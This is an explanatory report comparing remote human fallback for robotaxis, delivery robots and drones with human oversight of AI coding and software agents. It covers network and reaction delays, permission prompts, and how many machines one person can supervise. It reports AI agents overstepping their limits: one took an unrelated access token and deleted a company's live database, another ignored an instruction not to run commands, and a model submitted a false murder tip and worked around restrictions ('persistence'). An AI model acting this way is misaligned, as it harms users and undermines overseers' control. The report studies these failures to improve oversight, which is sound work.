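# What remote robot fallback teaches about human oversight of many fast AI agents

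## What is remote fallback, and why compare it with overseeing AI agents?

Remote fallback is when a distant person helps a robot, or takes it over, because the robot cannot proceed by itself. Companies that run driverless taxis, self-driving trucks, delivery robots and household humanoids all use some version of it. People now oversee software agents in a similar way. A software agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database, and somebody has to notice, judge and correct what it does. In this report, "overseer" means the person who does this for either a robot or a software agent.

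The robotaxi company Motional describes a typical case. A car reaches a pick-up zone with unusual traffic controls. Its software identifies the situation as unusual, stops the car safely and sends a request to a centre in Las Vegas, with a description of the scene and a proposed plan. A staff member there can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. The software then checks the surroundings again and moves the car only if it finds the manoeuvre safe. Motional described this process to Edward Markey, a US senator, in March 2026, after he had questioned seven companies about their remote staff. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with the self-driving truck company Aurora's answer, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

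A coding agent is a software agent that writes and runs programs. Suppose a developer tells one to clean up an old project, and after some minutes of work its next step is a command that deletes a folder. The tool that runs the agent pauses it, shows the command and waits for the developer to approve or reject it. This is a permission prompt, a request that stops a software agent until a person decides on its next action.

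The car and the agent halt for different reasons. Motional's car stops and asks for help because its software has classified the situation as one it may not handle well. A permission prompt usually appears because of a rule, such as one that requires approval for every deletion, whether or not the agent's own processing gave any sign of doubt. Such rules depend on someone guessing beforehand which kinds of action are dangerous.

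### Assistance, driving and watching

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, also provides the standard terms for helping road vehicles remotely. In remote assistance, a person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue a trip after meeting a situation it cannot manage, but the vehicle still controls its own movement. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes, accelerates or shifts gear in real time and can overrule the automated system. Many people call remote driving teleoperation, but the standard avoids that word because writers use it inconsistently.

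Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, used a double-parked car to explain the difference in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A driverless vehicle can get past the car only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane, so it signals a person in the operations centre. Wendling said the vehicle counts as Level 3 if that person steers it around with a joystick, but as Level 4 if the person sends instructions that it carries out on its own. A Level 3 system drives but needs a person ready to take over, whereas a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked at the roadside, without human help.

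The distinction determines who has to keep the vehicle safe while the person is still thinking. If a remote assistant is slow, the car should wait and the passenger will be late, but if a remote driver is slow, the car may hit something. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium's best-practice guide that both Waymo and Aurora cite, makes the same distinction. It describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions and recommendations, without direct control.

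Watching is a third activity, and people easily confuse it with the other two. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, the ability to turn one's attention to an alert when it comes. Someone who hears a fire alarm has not necessarily been monitoring it. A driver using adaptive cruise control, by contrast, must keep checking both the road and the system without waiting for a signal. Britain's standards body, BSI (2023), lists monitoring as a kind of remote operation alongside assistance and driving. But it classes a person who watches the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as a remote driver, even if that person never touches a control. That seems right, because a supervisor who glances at a map of the fleet and a person poised to brake are both watching, but only the person poised to brake has to react within moments.

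### Who does what in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has built its service around receptivity. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. They answer requests from the car's software, which can use or reject their advice. Waymo's letter to Markey adds that the software sends requests even when it could confidently proceed, and that it resolves the great majority of them itself before anyone replies. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the staff member then returns to a general pool. A separate team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Waymo has also built a tool that lets this team prompt a stopped car to move slowly off a fast road onto the shoulder, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

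Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its staff monitor the fleet and give guidance on request, such as assessing a scene or suggesting a path. Their screens show what the car's sensors detect and what its software plans to do next. But Zoox's letter also states that staff are not "in the loop" until a request arrives, so they probably monitor the fleet as a whole, and not in the way that BSI would class as driving.

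Tesla has run a driverless ride service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, and it gives its remote staff the most authority of the three. They work through a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will. Once connected, they can advise the car, change its path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, if everything else fails, drive it directly at low speed. In its letter, Tesla justifies this last resort as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or field technician. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may take direct control of a car in service.

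All of this information comes from the companies themselves, which provided it in February and March 2026. They described what the job involves, but all seven declined to disclose how often their vehicles receive human help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Delivery robots rely more openly on human takeover. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, describes the usual arrangement in the trade, in which each robot reports its status to an operations centre and a person can drive it out of trouble when it gets stuck. The figure in the title comes from the robots that Woowa Brothers runs in Seoul for its delivery service, Baemin. After two years of commercial service, they covered 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention. That is impressive, but it doesn't show how often a person had to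 step in. The remaining eight metres in every kilometre might mean one bad kerb a week or a difficult crossing on every trip, and those would be very different jobs for the operator.

The household humanoid NEO, from the company 1X, is an extreme case because its remote operators are less a fallback than a large part of the product. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes an "Expert Mode", in which owners schedule sessions for a person wearing a virtual-reality headset to operate the robot and do the harder chores on a list. Owners can also block parts of the home and have the software blur people out of the picture. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that remote operators would do most of the work at first, as The Jerusalem Post reported. In October 2026, with the robot on sale for about $20,000, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды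 наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described it as working under an operator's control. The sessions also supply data that 1X wants for training the robot to work without operators.

### How people oversee software agents

People usually oversee software agents by approving actions one at a time through permission prompts, watching a run in progress, or reviewing the finished result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the best close look at how this works, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers. The sample is small and skewed towards Microsoft, where 12 of the developers and the researchers themselves worked. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology. The study is still better evidence than most writing on the subject, which the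 researchers describe as largely conceptual.

These developers exercised much of their control before the agent did anything. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Others wrote standing instructions for a project, or drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into pieces small enough to test separately. A permission prompt enforces such decisions while the agent runs.

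Most of them never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did tended to skim. They noticed problems through indirect signs, such as a run that was taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect they watched so little because the tasks were small, and an agent that finishes quickly leaves little to watch. If so, watching so little may not suit longer runs, where there is more to miss. One developer also found that correcting an agent partway through a run seldom put it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

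Review took up most of the conversation. Developers read the changed code, ran tests, or asked another model to judge the output. They reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One approved every line in serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several found the reading laborious because they had not written the code themselves and had to reread it after each round of fixes.

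An AI agent's permission prompt most resembles remote assistance for robots, and watching an agent live corresponds to remote monitoring. Giving up on prompting and writing the crucial lines by hand, as one interviewed developer sometimes did, is roughly equivalent to remote driving. Review has no good counterpart on the road. Companies audit their remote sessions afterwards, when it is too late to undo a collision, but a developer can throw away bad code before anyone runs it. This advantage lasts only while the agent's mistakes stay in a draft. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that erased databases, which reviewing the code afterwards would not have prevented.

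### The worry about faster, more numerous and more capable systems

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody can yet guarantee success, so developers rely on people to catch problems that remain after training. The worry is that this safeguard weakens as the systems improve. That worry combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

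- **Speed.** The time between an agent's first harmful step and the harm itself becomes shorter than the time a person needs to understand the situation and stop it.
- **Number.** Agents multiply faster than overseers, so the attention available for each one falls, until some harmful actions get none.
- **Capability.** As systems take on harder work, people become less able to tell a good result from a subtly bad one. A system with aims of its own might also produce work that looks better than it is.

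A simple script can wipe a disk before anyone has read its first line of output. A single slow agent could write a proof or a security design that no available person can check. These problems need different remedies. Forcing a delay helps when agents are too fast, and adding staff helps when there are too many of them, but neither does much for an overseer who looks carefully and still cannot see what is wrong.

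Experience with remote robot fallback is most relevant to the speed and number of AI agents. It is less relevant to their capability, because the remote assistant usually judges the scene better than the car does. Nearly anyone can recognise an empty bag, for example. The claim about capability still applies in one respect, because the overseer of a machine that seldom errs has little to catch and may become less attentive.

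Research on scalable oversight addresses the capability claim and, to some extent, the other two. It seeks ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too large, too fast or too difficult for people to check directly. Most proposals use AI to help with the checking. Two models might argue for opposite answers before a human judge, on the theory that exposing a false argument is easier than finding the truth unaided. A model might also criticize another model's work for a person to weigh, or break a long task into parts that a person can check one by one. Researchers test whether people, or weaker models standing in for them, judge hard questions more accurately with this help than without it. They have not yet solved the problem that the helper may share the faults of the system under review, in which case its confident agreement is not a real check.

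### Why robots are a useful precedent

Remote fallback for robots is already used outside the laboratory. In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles giving more than 400,000 rides a week. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of November the fleet had grown to 4,488, the number of cars Waymo recalled after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Earlier that month Waymo had stopped all freeway driving in the United States following a ban in California, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). These failures happened on public roads where people could see them, whereas a company can often keep quiet about a coding agent that misbehaves on a private server.

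These failures also show a limit of helping only on request. If the software does not recognise that a lane is closed, the closure will not prompt it to request help, and staff who only answer requests will not be watching.

The record also covers enough years to show how the human job changes as the machines improve. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, after the cars had become better at changing lanes and steering around things, the share was about 6 percent, according to Motional's letter. Without totals, these shares don't show whether the staff had less to do, but they suggest that the requests staff handle early on are a poor guide to the ones they will handle later.

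Finally, outside investigators sometimes examine what the remote person did. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had told the senator that its software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, but in this case the software made the final decision and the car still passed the bus.

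## Can a person step in before the harm is done?

Whether a person can stop a machine in time depends on a chain of steps, each of which uses up some of the time available. When a remote driver takes over a car, the steps are roughly these:

1. The car's software, or somebody watching, detects a problem.
2. An alert reaches a person who is free to deal with it. If nobody is free, the request waits in a queue.
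3. Video and other sensor data travel from the car to that person's screen.
4. The person gains situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.
5. The person decides what to do.
6. The command travels back and the car carries it out.

The intervention works only if:

*detection + alert + transmission + understanding + decision + effect < time to harm*

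Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, when a child runs into the road 40 metres ahead. The car will reach the child in about 2.2 seconds. Stopping from that speed takes more than 20 metres, even with hard braking on a dry road, so the brakes have to come on within about one second. The first five steps and the command's transmission back to the car would have to fit into that second.

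A company can try to shorten the steps, such as with a faster network or clearer screens. It can also allow more time before harm occurs by making the machine slow down, stop or wait. Most of the robotaxi companies' answers to Senator Markey describe ways of making the machine wait, although much of the argument about them has focused on the network.

### How long the network takes

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the companies how long data takes to travel between a vehicle and its remote staff. The companies reported the one-way delay in milliseconds.

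| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

A dash means that the office published no figure. Aurora and Tesla supplied neither a typical delay nor a worst case.

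With a 250-millisecond delay, a member of Waymo's staff in the Philippines would see a car travelling at 40 mph about 4.5 metres, or one car length, behind its true position. A command would take about as long to travel back, so the car would cover nearly nine metres before even an instant reaction could affect it.

Such delays are a serious problem for remote driving because the person steers from old pictures, and by the time each correction arrives the error has changed. The senator's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for the warning that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office knows of no research or federal standard that sets a similar threshold for remote assistance.

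Tesla's speed limits for remote driving greatly reduce the damage a car can do during a network delay, though they don't shorten the delay itself. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can never drive it faster than 10 mph. The system also checks the quality of the connection before it accepts a command. During a delay of 250 milliseconds, a car travels 1.1 metres at 10 mph and 22 centimetres at 2 mph.

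### How long the person takes

For remote assistance, the network accounts for only a small part of the total delay. Waymo says in its letter that the average time between a car's request and the arrival of advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission in both directions and the time the staff member needs to review the scene and reply. Waymo gives no exact number, but if the wait were five seconds, a car that kept going at 40 mph would travel 89 metres before the advice arrived.

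The network would take up about half a second of those five seconds if the staff member were in the Philippines, and 0.3 seconds if they were in Arizona or Michigan. Moving every remote job to the United States would therefore save a fifth of a second, or 4 percent of the total. That looks like a weak reason to object to Waymo's overseas staffing, though the senator's office treats the longer delay as a serious risk. There may be good reasons to object, such as overseas staff knowing less about local traffic law.

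The office argues that every millisecond counts when a vehicle suddenly meets danger and needs guidance. Waymo replies that its cars don't use remote assistance to avoid collisions, because the onboard software does the braking and swerving. If so, nobody's safety depends on getting an answer a few hundred milliseconds sooner. If a car does sometimes need a person to save it from a crash, that person would still be several seconds too late, even with a perfect network. On these figures, I would not expect a faster connection to change the outcome in either case.

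Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before anyone answers, which shows that the software is often quicker than the person and that the cars ask early. A car that asks while it is still approaching a blocked lane doesn't need the answer yet, so it usually loses nothing if the reply is late. But an average response time of a few seconds can include some very slow replies, and those would matter most to a car that could not manage alone.

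Understanding the scene is probably the hardest of the six steps to speed up. Researchers who study takeovers usually put a volunteer in a driving simulator, let the car drive itself while the volunteer reads or plays a game, then sound an alarm and time the first movement of the wheel or pedals. This understates how long drivers take to understand the scene, because they can move the wheel before they know what is wrong. A remote helper starts with less information than a driver in the seat, who has at least felt the car's speed and may remember the last junction. The helper first sees the street when the request appears.

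The street also keeps changing while the remote assistant thinks. Waymo describes a remote assistant suggesting a route that the car delayed taking because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. Zoox likewise states in its letter that its cars will not act on guidance that conflicts with what they detect at that moment. When this check works, slow advice does not put anyone in danger.

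Several companies go further and require the vehicle to stay safe if no advice comes. In an example Interiano gives for Aurora, a truck that receives no reply pulls off the freeway by itself, which is one way to reach a minimal risk condition. Motional's requests typically come from cars that are stationary or moving very slowly. After a collision, an alert reaches Waymo's staff in about 100 milliseconds so they can confirm what happened, but the car should pull over whether or not they do.

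Robotaxi companies have mostly dealt with slow human reactions by giving people decisions that can wait. This arrangement fails if the car never requests help, as with the closed freeway lanes, no matter how quickly the staff would have answered.

### Permission prompts stop the clock

A permission prompt gives a software agent's overseer time to decide, as a stopped car does for a remote assistant. The overseer can take ten seconds or several days, even if the agent can write and run commands a thousand times faster than a person can read them.

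Waiting can cause problems too. An agent that halts halfway through moving a website to a new server may leave the site offline until its overseer returns. Similarly, a car that stops in a traffic lane may block traffic. But these problems usually build up slowly and visibly.

Watching a running agent is different because the agent keeps acting while the person thinks. The overseer has to notice a bad step in a stream of output, understand it, and stop the agent before the step takes effect. A remote driver on a fast road also has to act in time, but the car takes some time to reach whatever it hits, whereas a command to delete a database has no such delay.

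### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

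The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials. It looked for another way in and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also had permission to delete data. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway's system deleted the storage volume that held the live data, along with the backups attached to it.

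By Crane's account, this took nine seconds. Neither PocketOS nor Railway has published a second-by-second record, so the number is only a rough indication of how little time there was. Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) supports this, because until that week a deletion command sent directly to Railway's programming interface ran immediately and the sender could not undo it.

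A developer watching the agent would have had one decent chance to stop it, when it left its task and began searching an unrelated file for credentials. They would have had to recognize why that mattered. Stopping the agent after it sent the command would have achieved nothing, because the deletion was taking place on Railway's servers.

A permission prompt would have let a person check the command without time pressure, but it might not have saved the database, because the person would still have needed to know what to check. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers and did not show that it held live customer data. When asked afterwards why it had sent the command, the agent produced the explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but a tired developer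 looking at the same command could easily have made the same guess.

The agent's rules did not stop it either. Crane says the project's instructions and Cursor's own both prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. He also describes an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly attributed that failure to a critical bug. The user had noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do, and only the last step in the time budget failed. Typing an instruction to a model is much less reliable than using a control that cuts off its access.

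### How a delay changes the outcome

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported that PocketOS got its data back. Railway explained that it keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. But the recovery came too late for Saturday morning, when people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

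Railway already had a safeguard that might have prevented most of this. When a customer deleted a volume on its website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing the data, and the customer could cancel in the meantime. The agent sent its command by a route without this delay. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions sent through its programming interface.

The new rule gives a person far more time to step in. Crane says he had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was already too late under the old rule. With the new rule, he would have had more than 47 hours left to cancel the deletion himself, without needing to react faster or know more about databases. His service might still have gone down for a while.

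Abdelwahab sums up the policy as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway's own software agent follows a related rule by preparing destructive operations for the user to review before they take effect. This works like a permission prompt for a batch of changes, and it lets the user see a deletion next to the agent's other proposed changes.

Some actions cannot wait 48 hours, and others cannot be undone. Nobody can recall an email after the recipient has read it, or secret data after a stranger has copied it. Such actions have to be checked before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check for models that try to break out of a testing environment. When the check flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the check acts within moments, the person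 can take longer to investigate. But an attempt that the check misses goes ahead, and nobody is alerted.

### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

An incident at Anthropic shows the opposite failure, in which people had plenty of time to step in but did not. On July 18, 2026, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. The model filled in and submitted the site's form, indicating that it might know something about one of the murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them.

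Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the false tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. City authorities criticised the company for the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gave the delay as two months, but 81 days is closer to three.

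The tip would have caused harm if a detective had spent time on it, or if a victim's family had heard that somebody had come forward. Either would probably have taken hours or days, so a phone call the next morning would very likely have been soon enough. Anthropic's oversight played no part in preventing the harm, which was avoided because the tip had been marked as spam in the website's records and nobody had forwarded it to the police.

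The delay came from finding and reporting the submission, so a faster overseer would not have helped. A model that performs made-up tasks on random webpages presumably performs many of them, and one completed form looks much like the others. The remedy would be to search the records sooner or to block the model from submitting forms on real websites.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. That is the company's own assessment, but what happened to the Philadelphia tip is consistent with it.

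In a separate case that Fortune describes, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when the model cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a reason to put the pause in software that the agent cannot alter. If the pause depends on the model following an instruction, the person loses the extra time whenever the model fails to follow it.

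### What speed defeats and what it leaves intact

Oversight fails when it relies on a person interrupting a fast action already under way. A remote driver cannot reliably rescue a car at 40 mph, and a developer watching an agent's output cannot reliably stop a command that takes effect at once. Better screens and training might save a second or two, but people will still be slower than a machine that acts in milliseconds, and the gap will grow as agents become faster.

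Watching can still be useful over a whole run. If an agent spends six hours rewriting a program, a developer who notices after twenty minutes that it has misunderstood the task can prevent most of the wasted work. Whether a person can intervene in time depends on how quickly the damage becomes irreversible, which may have little to do with how quickly the agent writes.

A person can oversee a fast system when its actions wait for their decision. That is why remote assistance works for a stopped car, and why permission prompts and delayed deletions can work for agents. A person can also review finished work in time, as long as it is still a draft. People can audit past actions at any pace, but an audit can only limit the damage or prevent a repeat. The Philadelphia case shows how long it may take for anyone to act on what the records show.

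Even where a permission prompt still works despite an agent's speed, a faster agent spends a larger share of its time waiting for answers. Suppose an agent works for ten seconds between prompts, and its overseer takes fifteen seconds to read and answer each one. Each action takes 25 seconds, and the agent is idle for 60 percent of the time. If the developer switches to an agent ten times as fast, it works for one second and waits for fifteen, so each action takes 16 seconds. The developer gets only about 1.6 times as much work done, and the new agent is idle for 94 percent of the time.

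If the same developer spent three seconds on each prompt instead of fifteen, each action would take four seconds in total, and the work would go more than six times as fast as it did at the start. A faster agent therefore gives its overseer a strong reason to read less carefully or to turn the prompts off.

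## How many machines can one person oversee?

An overseer waiting for one machine can attend to another. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can handle before some of them wait too long for attention. The simplest estimate of fan-out uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to understand the machine's situation and deal with it.

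Suppose a delivery robot drives for six minutes before it gets stuck, and an operator needs two minutes to free it. While that robot is driving, the operator has time to free three others, and then the first one needs help again. The operator can therefore handle four robots:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 6 ÷ 2 + 1 = 4*

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives this formula from the share of a person's time that one robot takes. Here each robot needs two minutes out of every eight, or a quarter of the operator's time, so four robots use all of it. When somebody steers a car remotely, the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is close to one.

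Olsen and Goodrich warn that one person may not be able to run more robots just because each robot lasts longer without help. They imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic and might work alone for a long time, but the operator might spend so long writing the instructions that the robot demands more attention than a simpler one would. They also point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the obstacle that stops it. One person could handle more of these slow robots, but each would get less done.

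### What fills the interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into four parts. The operator chooses which robot to help, catches up on its situation, works out what it should do, and gives the command.

They compare the choice to a guard deciding which security camera to watch. If the screen shows each camera in turn, the guard doesn't have to choose but may miss a fast intruder. If software picks the camera with the most movement, the guard may end up watching trees blow in the wind. Guards who choose for themselves will probably choose better, but choosing takes time, and it takes longer with more cameras.

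However capable the robots are, the need to catch up after switching between them probably limits fan-out in the end. An operator who switches to a new robot gets its camera view, but has to remember or find out what is behind the robot. A mixed fleet is harder because the operator must also remember what each kind of robot can do.

The formula treats interaction time as fixed, but operators need more time per robot as the fleet grows. If the operator in the example needed three minutes per robot because there were so many to keep track of, the fan-out would be three instead of four.

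### Racing simulated robots through mazes

Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots in *Fan-out* (2004). They first measured neglect time by placing a robot at random in a maze and timing how long it ran before it stopped making progress. The results were too high because real users intervened sooner. They redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it a nearer goal because they didn't trust it with a distant one.

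Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command before it stops or receives another command:

*fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time*

This version has no "plus one" because it counts only machines that are working. The delivery robots in the example stand still while the operator frees them, so their activity time is six minutes and the formula gives three, the number driving at any moment while the operator frees a fourth. But a car keeps moving while somebody steers it, so the steering time counts as activity and the two formulas agree.

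In the main experiment, eight people raced to find ten targets in mazes they could not see until their robots had explored them. Olsen and Wood gave cash prizes to the three fastest in each race because some earlier volunteers had collected their pay without trying hard. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to manage, and the researchers recorded the average number moving. Simple robots drove straight ahead until they hit something. Bouncing robots could deflect off obstacles, and planning robots could detect nearby obstacles and find a way around them.

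| Type of robot | Obstacles fill 35% of the maze | Obstacles fill 22% | 35%, on a small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bouncing | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Planning | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The numbers in the table are average fan-outs. More capable robots raised the fan-out in every condition. An easier maze also raised it, nearly doubling it for the planning robots, while a small screen that forced people to scroll reduced it by about a fifth for the same robots. So the number of robots a person can handle is not fixed, even for a single type of robot.

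These races support the formula only indirectly. Olsen and Wood could not observe when someone was thinking about a particular robot, so they calculated the interaction time from the other two quantities. They checked whether it stayed about the same when the robots changed but the controls did not. It did in the two large-screen races, but on the small screen the simple robots needed noticeably more effort than the others.

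Olsen and Wood also varied the speed of the robots. When they made the bouncing robots five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6, because the robots reached trouble sooner and the people didn't think any faster. With the fastest simple robots, fan-out fell to 0.9, so one person could not keep even a single robot moving all the time.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) credits Olsen and Wood with finding a plateau at about eight robots, after which extra robots brought diminishing returns. Olsen and Wood's paper reports no such result. It only sketches a plateau to illustrate a way of measuring fan-out that they considered too expensive to use.

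### Machines that wait

The basic formula also assumes that each machine needs help just as the operator becomes free. Sometimes two machines will need help at the same time, and one has to wait. Crandall (2009) considers neglect time and interaction time valuable measures, but not rich enough by themselves.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected the formula by adding waiting time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a class presentation on their work by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), lists three reasons why a drone waits. The operator may be working on its problem, busy with other drones, or yet to respond to a change in the situation.

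Better automation can reduce the time drones spend in a queue, but someone still has to notice that a drone needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, studied a highly automated system in which the operator handled only exceptions. Delays in situation awareness still cut the operator's capacity by 36 percent compared with a model that ignored waiting, so a prediction of ten drones would fall to between six and seven.

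Vehicles also wait longer for attention when operators spend more of their time on tasks, as Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found in *Modeling Workload Impact*. A simulation that included this relationship reproduced the experimental data more accurately and made better predictions for other teams of vehicles. An extra machine therefore takes up some of the operator's time and makes the other machines wait longer. A company that staffs its control room so that everyone is always busy has given each operator well over the useful number of machines, even before a surge in requests.

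### Five, ten and fifteen drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested larger fleets with six experienced drone pilots, five of whom held a licence. Each pilot wore a headset showing a miniature city in which simulated drones inspected five buildings. The drones followed their routes automatically. The pilot relaunched them after charging, flew them by hand when they lost their GPS signal, and could send them to other parts of a building.

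Each pilot supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each, in varying order. Three times per session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions. Some questions were about the drones, such as how many had stopped and why, and others were about the mission, such as which building the fleet would finish next. A score of 1 means all the answers were right.

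| Drones | Awareness of drones | Awareness of mission | Workload (1–10) | Points inspected per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 5.8 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 6.3 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining situation awareness. Ten seems optimistic, because the pilots' knowledge of what the drones were doing dropped by about a quarter between five and ten drones, then barely changed as more were added. The pilots kept better track of the mission as a whole, but that would be little help if a drone they had lost track of was about to hit something.

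The drop in output at 15 drones is weaker evidence of an overloaded pilot than it looks, because the buildings had only 532 inspection points. At 32.1 points each, 15 drones would have inspected about 482 of them. Even with perfect supervision, the average could not have exceeded 35.5 points per drone. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation, meaning that extra robots add little because there isn't enough work for them.

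Before the main study, Xu and colleagues used the activity-time formula to choose the fleet sizes. They estimated that each drone would need attention about every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. They call this an upper bound because poor connections and higher stakes would slow pilots of real drones. The estimate also depends on timings from only three pilots and on the number of faults the researchers built into the simulation.

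With five drones, the pilots adjusted routes to finish buildings sooner, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alerts. One licensed pilot considered five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would supervise 15 only in a simulator. Six people are too few to establish a limit, and seven minutes is too short to show how anyone would cope near the end of a shift.

### One person, 174 robots

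One person can oversee far more robots by commanding them in groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a military field test in November 2021 in which one person controlled 84 flying and 90 ground robots. The operator could, for example, order a scan of an area from above, and the software would divide the area into regions and assign robots to them. Because one command served many robots, the interaction time for each was very short.

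The operator also had help from a commander who planned the mission, an engineer who monitored the network and the condition of individual robots, and a field crew that launched and recovered them. Taranta and colleagues settled on these roles after learning how much responsibility one person could handle without being overloaded. They also cite earlier research in which one person could command eight to twelve robots. One person therefore directed 174 robots while other people did much of the oversight.

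In an online game that Becker and colleagues built, players moved objects with a swarm of simulated robots that all obeyed the same command. Players who saw only the swarm's average position and spread finished faster than those who saw every robot. But that view would also hide a single robot that was doing something dangerous, so working with groups has a serious drawback for an overseer who has to catch one bad action among many harmless ones.

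### What Waymo's numbers mean

In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time. That is about 43 vehicles per person, four times the fan-out that Xu and colleagues estimated for drones.

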